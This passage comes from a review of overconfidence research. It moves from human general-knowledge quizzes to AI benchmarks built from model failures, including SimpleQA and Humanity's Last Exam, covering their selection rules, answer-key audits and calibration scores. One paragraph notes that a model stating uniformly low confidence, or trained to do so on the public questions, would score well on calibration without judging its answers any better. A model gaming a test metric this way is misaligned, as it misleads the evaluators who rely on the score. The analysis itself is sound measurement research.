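After both corrections, the line predicts an overconfidence score of only +3 at 50% correct and −6 at 100%. Juslin and colleagues wrote that these results, if correct, refute Griffin and Tversky's theory of strength and weight. That claim is too strong, because the interval around the slope of −0.20 includes zero but also extends to −0.47, which is not far from the uncorrected slope for all the representative sets.

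They also warned that mistakes can accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. There are specific reasons to think each correction removes too much.

Splitting the questions prevents luck in one half from affecting the overconfidence score. But that luck still spreads the sets out along the accuracy axis, which flattens any real slope, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Luck also matters more in a half set because it has fewer questions. Let $V$ be the variance of long-run accuracy between sets, $s$ the variance that luck adds to a whole set and $\beta$ the slope against long-run accuracy. If a half set has twice as much variance from luck, and luck in mean confidence is small enough to ignore, then

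$$\frac{\beta V - s}{V+s} = -0.63 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\beta V}{V+2s} = -0.42$$

Solving these gives $s/V \approx 0.17$ and $\beta \approx -0.57$. On this estimate, luck explains little of the original slope of −0.63. Removing another 0.22 for the ends of the scale would leave about −0.35, not −0.20. The estimate is as uncertain as the two slopes it comes from, so it can't reliably replace the published figure, but it shows that a real, moderate hard-easy effect is compatible with the data.

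The correction for scale ends depends on how much noise people add when they state their confidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated that noise by fitting a model in which people know exactly how good their cues are and make errors only when they state their confidence. The model explained 99% of the variance in 12 data points. But Merkle noted in 2009 that the noise term in models of this kind can also reproduce the effects of several systematic biases. If the estimated noise includes some bias, correcting for the noise removes that bias too.

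Juslin and colleagues also sorted the sets by mean confidence instead of accuracy, because luck affects mean confidence less. Overconfidence was near zero for representative sets and clearly positive for selected ones, and its slope against mean confidence did not differ reliably from zero for either type. This supports their view of sampling, but it is a weak test for a remaining slope because mean confidence varied little between sets (a standard deviation of 4 points).

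### Results by topic

Klayman and colleagues ran three experiments to separate systematic overconfidence from the overconfidence that is statistically inevitable when judgments are imperfect. They found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions. Juslin and colleagues report that when Klayman's group applied the split-sample method to eight topics, no significant hard-easy effect remained.

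Overconfidence still differed systematically between topics, but not according to how hard the topics were. Similarly, Hoffrage found that people were equally accurate on German and American cities but not equally overconfident. The eight topics are enough to show that people can be overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, but too few to rule out a moderate effect of difficulty.

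The pooled data are consistent with such differences. Overconfidence on the 35 representative sets averaged +1 point, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Some of that spread is due to chance, but a researcher who draws questions at random from a single topic could easily find several points of overconfidence or underconfidence that would not appear on another topic.

### Objections to the pooled comparison

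The researchers in these studies did not randomly assign quizzes to be selected or representative. The studies also differed in participants, topics and instructions, and Juslin and colleagues acknowledged that these differences call for caution in drawing causal conclusions. Random sampling also requires a list to draw from, which favors topics such as cities, countries and US states over the mixture of subjects in an ordinary quiz. The strongest evidence for a causal effect is still Juslin's 1994 experiment, in which the selected and random questions came from the same population.

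About half of the representative sets came from the Uppsala laboratory, whose members had proposed a version of the theory under test. The representative studies had more Swedish participants and the selected studies had more American ones, so Juslin and colleagues checked whether nationality could explain their result. Overconfidence did not differ significantly between Swedish participants and others on either type of set. The difference in overconfidence between selected and representative sets was significant in both groups, but it was larger for Swedes, for whom the comparison was mainly between random sets from Uppsala and selected sets from Gothenburg. The result therefore does not depend on a single laboratory, although the size of the difference might.

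Before the review, several researchers had argued that random sampling does not eliminate overconfidence. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* that biased selection of questions could not explain it. In a 1997 commentary, *On the Calibration of Probability Judgments*, Gideon Keren wrote that enough studies had found overconfidence with carefully randomized questions. He also thought there was enough evidence to reject the claim that overconfidence was entirely a statistical artifact.

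Juslin and colleagues replied that these findings came from hard questions. In Griffin and Tversky's study of US states, people got 68% right when comparing populations, 51% for voting rates and 49% for levels of education. Juslin and colleagues observed that researchers could use the same method to demonstrate a bias toward underconfidence by repeatedly testing people on very easy questions. They had found no study with random sampling in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

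Hoffrage's experiment with German and American cities may be an exception. Participants got 75.7% of the German pairs right and were overconfident on them by 3.8 points. That is about three standard errors above zero if their overconfidence varied about as much as the Konstanz students' did. But 3.8 points is small, and the same participants were underconfident about American cities.

The reply is more effective against the claim that people are overconfident about everything they think they know than against the claim that their bias depends on the question. Juslin and colleagues regarded evidence of bias as unequivocal only if overconfidence appeared at most levels of difficulty. Griffin and Tversky's theory could be true and still fail that test, because it predicts overconfidence for some kinds of evidence and underconfidence for others. The corrected slopes are more relevant to their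 theory, but they are too imprecise to show whether it is right.

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, provided evidence that random error does not fully explain overconfidence. They developed a method to calculate how much overconfidence random error would produce in a calibrated judge, and people in their new study were clearly more overconfident than that. The choice of questions could still have contributed in that study, since misleading questions would also make a calibrated judge more overconfident than random error alone would.

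Juslin and colleagues cited both this study and the one by Brenner and colleagues as examples of research with difficult questions, but they pooled neither. The new experiment by Brenner and colleagues would not have qualified, because people had to predict a stranger's answers from a personality profile, which is not a test of general knowledge.

### Changing how people consider the answers

Experimenters can also look for a bias directly by keeping the questions the same and changing how people think about them. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, tested the idea that people consider mainly the answer that seems more familiar. In their model, someone asked whether Shakespeare was born in Stratford or London quickly senses which place fits better, then searches memory for an explanation of why that answer is true. If they find a reasonable one, they give the other answer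 little attention.

In the usual procedure, participants choose an answer and say how likely it is to be correct. In the new one, they choose an answer, then see the question with only one of the two options and give the probability that it is true, as if they had never seen the other. They repeat this for the other option, and the researchers combine the two probabilities into a final confidence figure. If people already weigh both answers properly, the new procedure should make no difference. The theory of probabilistic mental models also predicts no difference, because under that theory a single cue decides both the answer and the confidence.

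Considering the answers separately reduced confidence and overconfidence in two experiments. Sieck and colleagues concluded that fixing on one option contributes to overconfidence. The results are good evidence that confidence depends on more than the validity of one cue, but weaker evidence that people were too confident to begin with. Any procedure that lowers confidence will improve the score on a set of questions that makes people look overconfident. On a typical representative set, where people are overconfident by only about 1 point, the same procedure might make them underconfident.

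In an earlier experiment of this kind, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people were less overconfident when they wrote down reasons for and against each answer. Sieck and colleagues report that later researchers had difficulty replicating this result. *Known Unknowns* (2015) reports that overconfidence on two-choice questions varied by topic and fell when people considered what they did not know.

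### Interval estimates

People show much stronger overconfidence when they give ranges for numerical answers. For example, a researcher might ask for a range that the participant is 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. A calibrated person's ranges would contain the answer nine times out of ten, but Moore and Healy report that people's 90% ranges contain it less than half the time. In one set of experiments, Klayman and colleagues also found pronounced overconfidence with ranges but little with two-choice questions.

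The choice of questions is unlikely to explain an effect this large. To reduce a calibrated person's success rate from 90% to 50%, question writers would have to be nine times as likely to keep a question whose answer fell outside the person's range as one whose answer fell inside it. That is a retention ratio of 0.11, compared with about 0.69 for the average selected two-choice quiz.

Random error is a better candidate, because it does more damage to ranges than to two-choice answers. Suppose someone's uncertainty about a quantity follows a bell curve, and they give a 90% range of exactly the right width but center it one standard deviation too high. The range will contain the answer only 74% of the time. A range centered equally far too low misses just as often, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. In *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999), Juslin,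 Wennerholm and Olsson found that random error could account for most of the difference between ranges and other formats. They also found a modest bias from anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it.

Overconfidence that comes from ignoring one's own errors is still a failure of calibration. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues asked people to judge how likely different values of a quantity were. People's distributions were about as spread out as the real values, but they should have been wider because people were also unsure where those values were centered. For example, someone may know how much daily temperatures in a city vary without knowing the average temperature. If their estimates vary only as much as the temperatures do, they will be overconfident. Soll and colleagues found that people know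 they lack such knowledge but do not know how to account for this in their estimates.

Juslin and colleagues limited their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, mainly two-choice ones. They did not extend it to estimates given as ranges, or to people's tendency to think that good things are more likely to happen to them than to others. They suggested that judging one's own abilities and prospects may differ from judging a fact about geography, but researchers had not yet tested this.

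### Differences between people

Klayman and colleagues also found that some people were consistently more overconfident than others. A biased choice of questions does not easily explain these differences when everyone answers the same questions. The choice can still affect individual scores, since misleading questions most affect people who rely on the cue that fails. Differences in knowledge also complicate comparisons between people, because the hard-easy effect makes those who know less look more overconfident.

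In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two rival research teams tried to avoid both problems. They agreed on the tests and registered their predictions before collecting data. They gave 942 US adults new tasks on which success apparently depended on chance, so that differences in skill would not distort the measure. People who were more confident on one task also tended to be more confident on the others. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) measured each participant's overconfidence in different subjects, in different forms and at different times, and also concluded that overconfidence is a stable trait.

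These findings are compatible with the near-zero average overconfidence on representative question sets, because people who are always too confident and people who are always too cautious can cancel out in a group average. But the findings rule out the view that overconfidence comes only from the choice of questions.

Nobody appears to have repeated the pooled comparison with the studies published since 1998. Olsson, who co-wrote the 2000 review, returned to the subject in *Measuring overconfidence* (2014) because writers on business and finance often cite the psychological studies to explain failed start-ups and bad investments. Olsson again warned against concluding that people overestimate their accuracy just because their mean confidence exceeds their proportion of correct answers.

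## Records of how AI test questions were chosen, and audits of their answer keys

In many of the human studies that Juslin and colleagues pooled, the quiz writers did not describe how they chose their questions. The builders of AI tests have usually published their selection rules, including which models they used as filters and how many of those models had to fail a question for it to be included. We can use these rules to tell where the selection formula applies. They also help explain why some of these tests have many errors in their answer keys.

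### ImageNet-A and TruthfulQA

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) chose 200 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, and downloaded photographs that users of public websites had tagged with those categories. They then ran two versions of a popular classifier, ResNet-50, on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear (many Persian cats were misclassified as lynxes) and picked clear images by hand.

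For dragonflies, they published the count at each stage. Of the 81,413 photographs they downloaded, 8,925 got past the two classifiers, and 1,452 of those remained after the limit on repeated confusions. They picked 80, although they could have used hundreds more.

This rule removed any photograph that was classified correctly even once in 20 tries, so few of the remaining photographs can have been misclassified by chance. The errors were also widely shared. DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used in the filtering, got about 2% of the images right, roughly 90 points below its usual accuracy.

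Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested each one several times on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. They dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 questions, using what they had learned about what fooled the model, but did not test these on it. In describing the procedure, they do not say how many questions they dropped.

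### Tests of factual knowledge

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had human trainers write short factual questions, each with a sourced answer. The trainer then read four answers from OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to write a different question. All four answers came from versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when the researchers replaced one version with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in some easier questions. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two trainers agreed. The finished test has 4,326 questions.

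An answer marked "not attempted" did not count as a failure, so the trainer had to discard any question that all four models declined to answer. The rule therefore favored questions that models answered wrongly over questions they declined to answer. The effect was probably small for the GPT-4 models, since GPT-4o declined to answer only 1% of the questions in the finished test.

Trainers could also learn which subjects the models reliably got wrong, and then had little reason to look for others. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), who revised the test in *SimpleQA Verified*, suspect that such clusters each came from a single trainer responding to badly designed incentives.

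Haas and colleagues reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, left out websites that restrict their use by AI companies, and evened out the topics and types of answer. When they had to choose which questions to keep, they generally preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. They had 1,073 questions after correcting errors, but the corrections had made the test easier, so they dropped 73 that the leading models all answered correctly.

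The effect of this last filter can be estimated from the published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the three filter models. Its score fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, but the two are nearly equal here because the model attempted 99% of the questions. About 71 of the 73 dropped questions must have been ones it got right, which gives a retention ratio of 0.89. After this filter, a calibrated model would still get 89% of questions right where it was 90% confident. The last filter was therefore mild, and most of the selection had happened when the trainers wrote the questions.

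Average scores on the old and new versions were almost the same, but three models did significantly worse on the new one. GPT-4o, itself a filter model, scored 3.5 points lower. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which come from the same company as another filter model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Phang and colleagues had also found, in older models, that scores fell most for the models most closely related to the filter.

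*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a test whose questions were filtered using models separate from those to be ranked. The builders collected questions that many users had shown interest in, choosing the less common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, supplied provisional answers. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, then answered without search. The builders kept a question only if none of the five matched the provisional answer, and three people checked each remaining question. The test has 2,104 questions.

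The builders filtered questions with open-weight models so that the filtering would be "unbiased" toward the commercial models they wanted to compare. "Unbiased" is too strong, since models from different companies share many errors. But strong models can still do well on the filtered questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 76% right, as one would expect from a later model that is much better than the filter models. It may also have had an advantage, because the test includes only questions for which an earlier Gemini model had found an answer.

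### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest selection rule of these language tests. It has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. Contributors first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. If a question required an exact answer, every model had to fail. If it was multiple-choice, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and every contributor of an accepted question could be a co-author.

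Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) add in the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates. The organizers took the public questions and a private set from those candidates.

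These counts limit how much overconfidence selection can explain. Each filter model failed nearly all of the 13,000 questions, so it was wrong on at least about 19% of the 70,000 attempts and right on at most about 81%. A calibrated filter model could therefore have averaged at most about 81% confidence over the attempts. This limit is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, so the attempts were not all different questions.

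| Test | Who supplied the items | Filter models | Rule for keeping an item | Record of rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Users of photo websites | Two ResNet-50 classifiers | Both wrong on all ten crops, with at most 15% confidence in the correct category | Counts by stage for dragonflies |
| TruthfulQA, 437 items | The researchers | GPT-3 | Not consistently right over several answers | No count given |
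| TruthfulQA, 380 items | The researchers | None | The researchers expected errors | No count given |
| SimpleQA | Human trainers | Four answers, mostly from GPT-4 models | At least one answer incorrect | No count given |
| SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Preferably all wrong; at the end, not all right | Counts by stage, and the original test is public |
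| FACTS Parametric | Questions of interest to users | Five open-weight models | All wrong | No count given |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academics and other experts | Four models, or six for text-only items | All wrong, or all but one on multiple choice | Counts by stage |

### Where the selection formula applies

The selection formula applies most directly when the model being tested was also used to filter the questions, as GPT-4o was for Humanity's Last Exam. The pool is then the set of candidate questions, although the model may not repeat all of its errors. Phan and colleagues report that models got a few of the final questions right, which they attribute to inconsistent answers and multiple-choice guessing. They deliberately kept these questions.

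Most published results come from models that were not used to filter the questions. Applying the formula to these results requires the correlation between the tested model's errors and the filtering model's errors, which none of these builders reports. Researchers could estimate it for the later stages of SimpleQA Verified, because the rejected questions are available and new models can be tested on them. For the other tests, they would have to assemble a new pool of candidate questions.

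The formula is of little use when writers guess which questions will mislead, as with TruthfulQA's 380 untested questions, because researchers can't calculate a retention ratio without a recorded pool. They can instead compare the chosen questions with a random sample from the same subject, as Juslin did with human question writers in 1994. Guesswork also entered the other language tests, since question writers for SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam saw how the models responded and could adjust their next questions.

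A few rules selected questions by confidence as well as correctness, which violates the formula's main assumption. ImageNet-A's 15% limit removed photographs that the classifier got wrong but for which it gave the right answer a probability above that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 images of things outside the classifier's categories. They kept only images that ResNet-50 assigned to some category with high confidence, which guaranteed that ResNet-50 would be both confident and wrong on every image in the set.

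### Why selecting failures collects wrong keys

Suppose 3% of the candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and a model gets 80% of the sound questions right. Out of 1,000 candidates, it gets 194 of the 970 sound ones wrong. It also appears to fail on the 30 with wrong keys, because its correct answers don't match the keys. Questions with wrong keys then make up 30 of the 224 apparent failures, or 13%, compared with 3% of all candidates.

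In general, if a share $w$ of keys is wrong and the model gets a share $a$ of the sound questions right,

$$\text{share of apparent failures with wrong keys} = \frac{w}{w+(1-w)(1-a)}$$

If 3% of questions have wrong keys and only the questions a model fails are kept, wrongly keyed questions make up 6% of those kept when the model gets half of the sound questions right, 38% when it gets 95% right and 76% when it gets 99% right. Filtering with better models therefore leaves a larger proportion of bad questions. Requiring several models to fail has the same effect, because fewer sound questions are missed by all of them, while every model that knows the correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

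The formula assumes that no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. When a model makes the same mistake as the question writer, the test builder counts its answer as correct and drops the question. The wrong keys that remain are therefore mostly on questions that the models answered correctly or got wrong in a different way.

Questions with wrong answer keys distort measured calibration the most. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 2,000 questions with 95% confidence, and 60 of them have wrong keys. The model gets 97 of the 1,940 questions with correct keys wrong. It actually gets 57 of the other 60 right, but the test builder marks all 60 wrong. If the builder keeps only the 157 questions marked wrong and scores the same answers, the model has 95% confidence and 0% accuracy. With correct keys, its accuracy on those questions would be 36%. Wrong keys therefore account for 36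 of the 95 points of apparent overconfidence, and selecting questions the model actually got wrong accounts for the other 59.

Unlike a chance error, a wrong key will also mark the next well-informed model wrong. If 15% of the keys on a finished test are wrong, a model that knows every answer and is always certain will score 85% and look overconfident by 15 points. Wrong keys can add at most 15 points to any model's overconfidence score on that test, because correcting them can change the result on only 15% of the questions. They add much less for a weak model that knows few of those answers.

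The problem can arise even when few of the original labels are wrong. If users had mistagged just 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs, and the classifiers failed to find a dragonfly in any of those, about 814 mistagged photographs would have passed the filter, making up 9% of the 8,925 that passed. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorize the categories and inspect the images over several months, and estimated that people could classify about 90% of the final set correctly.

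### Audits of TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Lin and colleagues asked two outside researchers to check TruthfulQA. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and disagreed with the key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspected that some of the mistakes were the checkers' own, partly for lack of time, so the share of wrong answers in the key is probably lower than 6% to 7%.

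Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 random questions from the finished SimpleQA. The automatic grader marked 56 answers as wrong, and the researchers examined each one:

- 15 were correct answers that the grader had misjudged.
- 7 were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year.
- 6 contradicted the source that the trainer had cited.
- 28 revealed a real problem with the question or key.

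An estimated 3% or so of the test's questions are faulty. Many of these were ambiguous or had reputable sources that disagreed on the answer. For example, one question did not say whether it meant driving or flying distance. The estimate would miss errors that all three trainers copied from the same unreliable web pages. It is still low for a test built from questions that AI models had answered wrongly, probably because a question was kept only if a second trainer reached the same answer.

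A 3% error rate in SimpleQA's answer key matters little for the models of the time. GPT-4o gave answers graded as incorrect to 61% of the questions, so errors in the key could account for at most about one in 20 of those answers.

Haas and colleagues used several models with web search to look for sources that conflicted with the answer key. Among questions with non-numerical answers, they dropped those that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, and corrected keys where they could. They dropped numerical questions when the sources' figures were not within 5% of the key. In all, they removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%), but they did not report how many keys they corrected.

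This 12% is consistent with the earlier 3% because Haas and colleagues applied a different standard and had already favored questions that three models failed, which would have raised the share of faulty ones. Their published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro was marked right on about 36% of the removed questions and 56% of those that remained. Faulty answer keys would cause such a difference, but so would obscure subjects with poor sources.

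They also replaced exact numerical keys with acceptable ranges. The old key for the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, so an answer of 8,333 counted as wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, or about 1% on either side. The width of the range depends on the kind and size of the quantity. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%, as about 20 of its 1,073 answers went from wrong to right.

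### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam had a stricter filter but a weaker check of its answer keys. Its expert reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models' answers matched none of those keys, these questions would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 sent to review, or 16%. The true rate among the attempts is unknown, but even a low rate could have caused a serious problem.

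Phan and colleagues ran two audits before release, each on a sample of 300 questions. Experts from leading US research universities reviewed the questions, and the original contributors could reply to objections. After the first audit, the organizers removed or revised questions with faults like those the experts had found, such as dependence on rounded numbers. They estimated from the second audit that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. After release, they paid people to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full.

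Another of their checks may have slightly increased the share of wrong keys. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those that were easy to look up. This check would usually miss a question with a wrong key, because a model that found the true answer online would be marked wrong.

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse, a research organization that develops AI for science, judged about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading in 2025. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the answer keys with published research, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

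Phan and colleagues responded to an outside audit, evidently this one, by reviewing questions in biology, chemistry and health again. They found disagreement on about 18% of them. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to the outside result. They argued that each question needs several reviewers because one expert may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. They also said that some answers come from contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

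The first argument is a good reason to prefer 18% to 25%, although giving contributors a chance to defend their keys may also have hidden some errors. The other two are less reassuring for anyone measuring calibration. If an answer rests on unpublished experience, or is only the most plausible of several, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model that confidently disagrees with it is wrong. The organizers promised a regularly updated version of the test, HLE-Rolling, to deal with reported errors.

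The largest audit came from Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several AI models also attempted the question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then made the decision, and accepted 668 questions without changes.
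2. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. Models suggested further corrections, and internal experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

The remaining 689 questions stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them. These questions are not necessarily wrong. Some of the 1,143 revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, not in the answer key, which does not affect a model's score.

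One of the corrected keys was for a question about a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, but the correct answer was the midbrain. A model that confidently said "midbrain" would have been marked wrong. In every subject where Zhai and colleagues classified the faults, most of the faulty answers were incorrect rather than incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted.

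They then tested models on the original and revised versions, using only questions without images. The calibration error here is a smoothed root-mean-square version.

| Model | All questions: accuracy | All questions: calibration error | Changed questions: accuracy | Changed questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
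| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or key had changed. Accuracy rose about four times as much on these questions as on the whole test, so they must make up roughly a quarter of it. That is more than the 15.4% Phan and colleagues estimated, but it includes questions with corrected wording or notation as well as those with corrected keys.

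Repairing the faulty questions and answer keys removed a large part of the calibration error on the changed questions, but only between an eighth and a fifth of the error on the whole test for the models with published figures. The faults therefore contributed to the apparent overconfidence.

The measured improvement in accuracy may be too large or too small. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but a key that differed from the models' answers was more likely to be rechecked than a wrong key that matched them. This would exaggerate the gain. However, the comparison on all questions apparently includes the 689 uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys, and these could make the gain look smaller than it is.

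Models were also somewhat less confident when a question's wording was faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired such questions, the models' mean confidence rose by between about 2 and 11 points. A careful reader can notice a missing condition or a contradiction, but a clearly worded question gives no sign that its answer key is wrong, so models cannot lower their confidence in response to that error.

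## Calibration scores reported on tests built from model failures

Wrong answer keys explain only a small part of the large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam. When Phan and colleagues released the test in early 2025, the models they tried got less than 10% of the questions right, and nearly all had calibration errors above 80 points.

### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues asked each model to explain its reasoning, give a final answer and state its confidence in it from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compared the answers with the answer key. The researchers then calculated the root-mean-square calibration error.

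The first eight rows below come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The last four come from the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues set up with the company Scale AI.

| Model | Filter model? | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
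| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | No | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

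The last column is the sum of the two before it. Mean confidence cannot be higher than that sum, because the overconfidence score is never larger than the root-mean-square error.

### Calibration error at very low accuracy

When a model gets almost everything wrong, its calibration error is little more than its mean confidence. Let $C$ be the mean confidence and $A$ the accuracy. The overconfident gaps minus the underconfident ones equal $C-A$, and the underconfident gaps cannot add up to more than $A$. The expected calibration error, which adds both kinds together, must therefore satisfy

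$$C - A \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; C + A$$

At 3% accuracy, the expected calibration error is within 3 points of the mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90% confidence and 20 with 40% confidence, so its mean confidence is 80%. If three answers are right, all in the more confident group, its expected calibration error is 77 points and its root-mean-square calibration error is 79.

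A calibration error of this kind shows almost nothing about whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o got about 68 of the 2,500 questions right, so its calibration error would hardly have changed even if it had recognized all of those answers as correct and given them 100% confidence.

The error is also easy to reduce without making a model better at judging its own answers. A model that stated 3% confidence on every question would have scored almost perfectly on calibration in early 2025. Developers of later models could have trained them to state low confidence on similar questions, since the test questions have been public since the release.

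By a rough calculation, GPT-4o was probably overconfident before any filtering, by at least 8 points or so. If its confidence varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, its mean confidence was about 89%. The counts of attempted and accepted questions imply that a calibrated filter model's confidence could have averaged at most about 81% over the contributors' attempts, and removing the questions it answered correctly would have lowered that average further. Selection could account for most of the remaining gap, but so could further overconfidence, because GPT-4o may have answered far fewer than 81% of the attempted questions correctly.

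### Models that played no part in the filtering

The filter models were bound to score near zero, but other models of similar ability did no better. In February 2026, Phan and colleagues' leaderboard listed Llama 4 Maverick at 5.7% correct with a calibration error of 83, Mistral Medium 3 at 4.5% with an error of 77, and Amazon's Nova Pro at 4.4% with an error of 80.

The four filter models in the table have an average calibration error of 86. Three other models, together with DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and GLM 4.5 (8.3% correct, error 79), average 78. At such low accuracy, the 8-point difference mostly means that the filter models stated higher confidence. Filtering is unlikely to be the cause, because selecting questions by a model's errors should slightly lower its mean confidence.

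The other models may have scored low because they share the filter models' mistaken beliefs, or because the questions are hard in ways a model could recognize, in which case a calibrated model would have been less confident. Many of the questions do look hard. For example, one asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. But models now get more than 90% right on older tests of academic knowledge, so a model that has mostly seen questions like the ones on those tests has some reason to expect success.

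### What happened as accuracy rose

In August 2025, the best score on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard was 25%, with a calibration error of 50. By December 2026, the best was 55%, with an error of 39. Of the 55 models that Phan and colleagues then listed, 53 had a calibration error. Grouping them by accuracy gives these averages:

| Accuracy | Number of models | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Sum |
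|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 22 | 6% | 80 | 86 |
| 10% to 20% | 13 | 15% | 64 | 79 |
| 20% to 30% | 7 | 24% | 54 | 78 |
| Over 30% | 11 | 41% | 45 | 86 |

Accuracy is 35 points higher in the top group than in the bottom group, and calibration error is 35 points lower. The same pattern would appear if the better models stated the same confidence as the weaker ones but got more questions right. The better models' confidence may be a few points lower, because the root-mean-square error exceeds the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more when the gaps are small. But higher accuracy can explain most of the drop in calibration error, without any improvement in how models judge their own answers.

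Higher accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be. In September 2026 the organizers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 got 80% of them right, so its overconfidence score could not have exceeded 20 points, even if it had been certain of every answer.

The group averages don't show the large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4% right and had a calibration error of 51. Another model on the leaderboard got 46.5% right but had an error of 20, so its mean confidence was at most 67%.

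Question selection is unlikely to explain a difference this large between two models with the same accuracy on the same questions. Suppose Gemini averaged 95% confidence and the other model 65%. If both had been calibrated on the pool of candidate questions, the filter would have had to select for Gemini's errors about ten times as strongly as for the other model's. An earlier Gemini model was one of the filter models, so it is plausible that the filter selected more strongly for Gemini's errors, but a simpler explanation is that the two models differ in the confidence they state.

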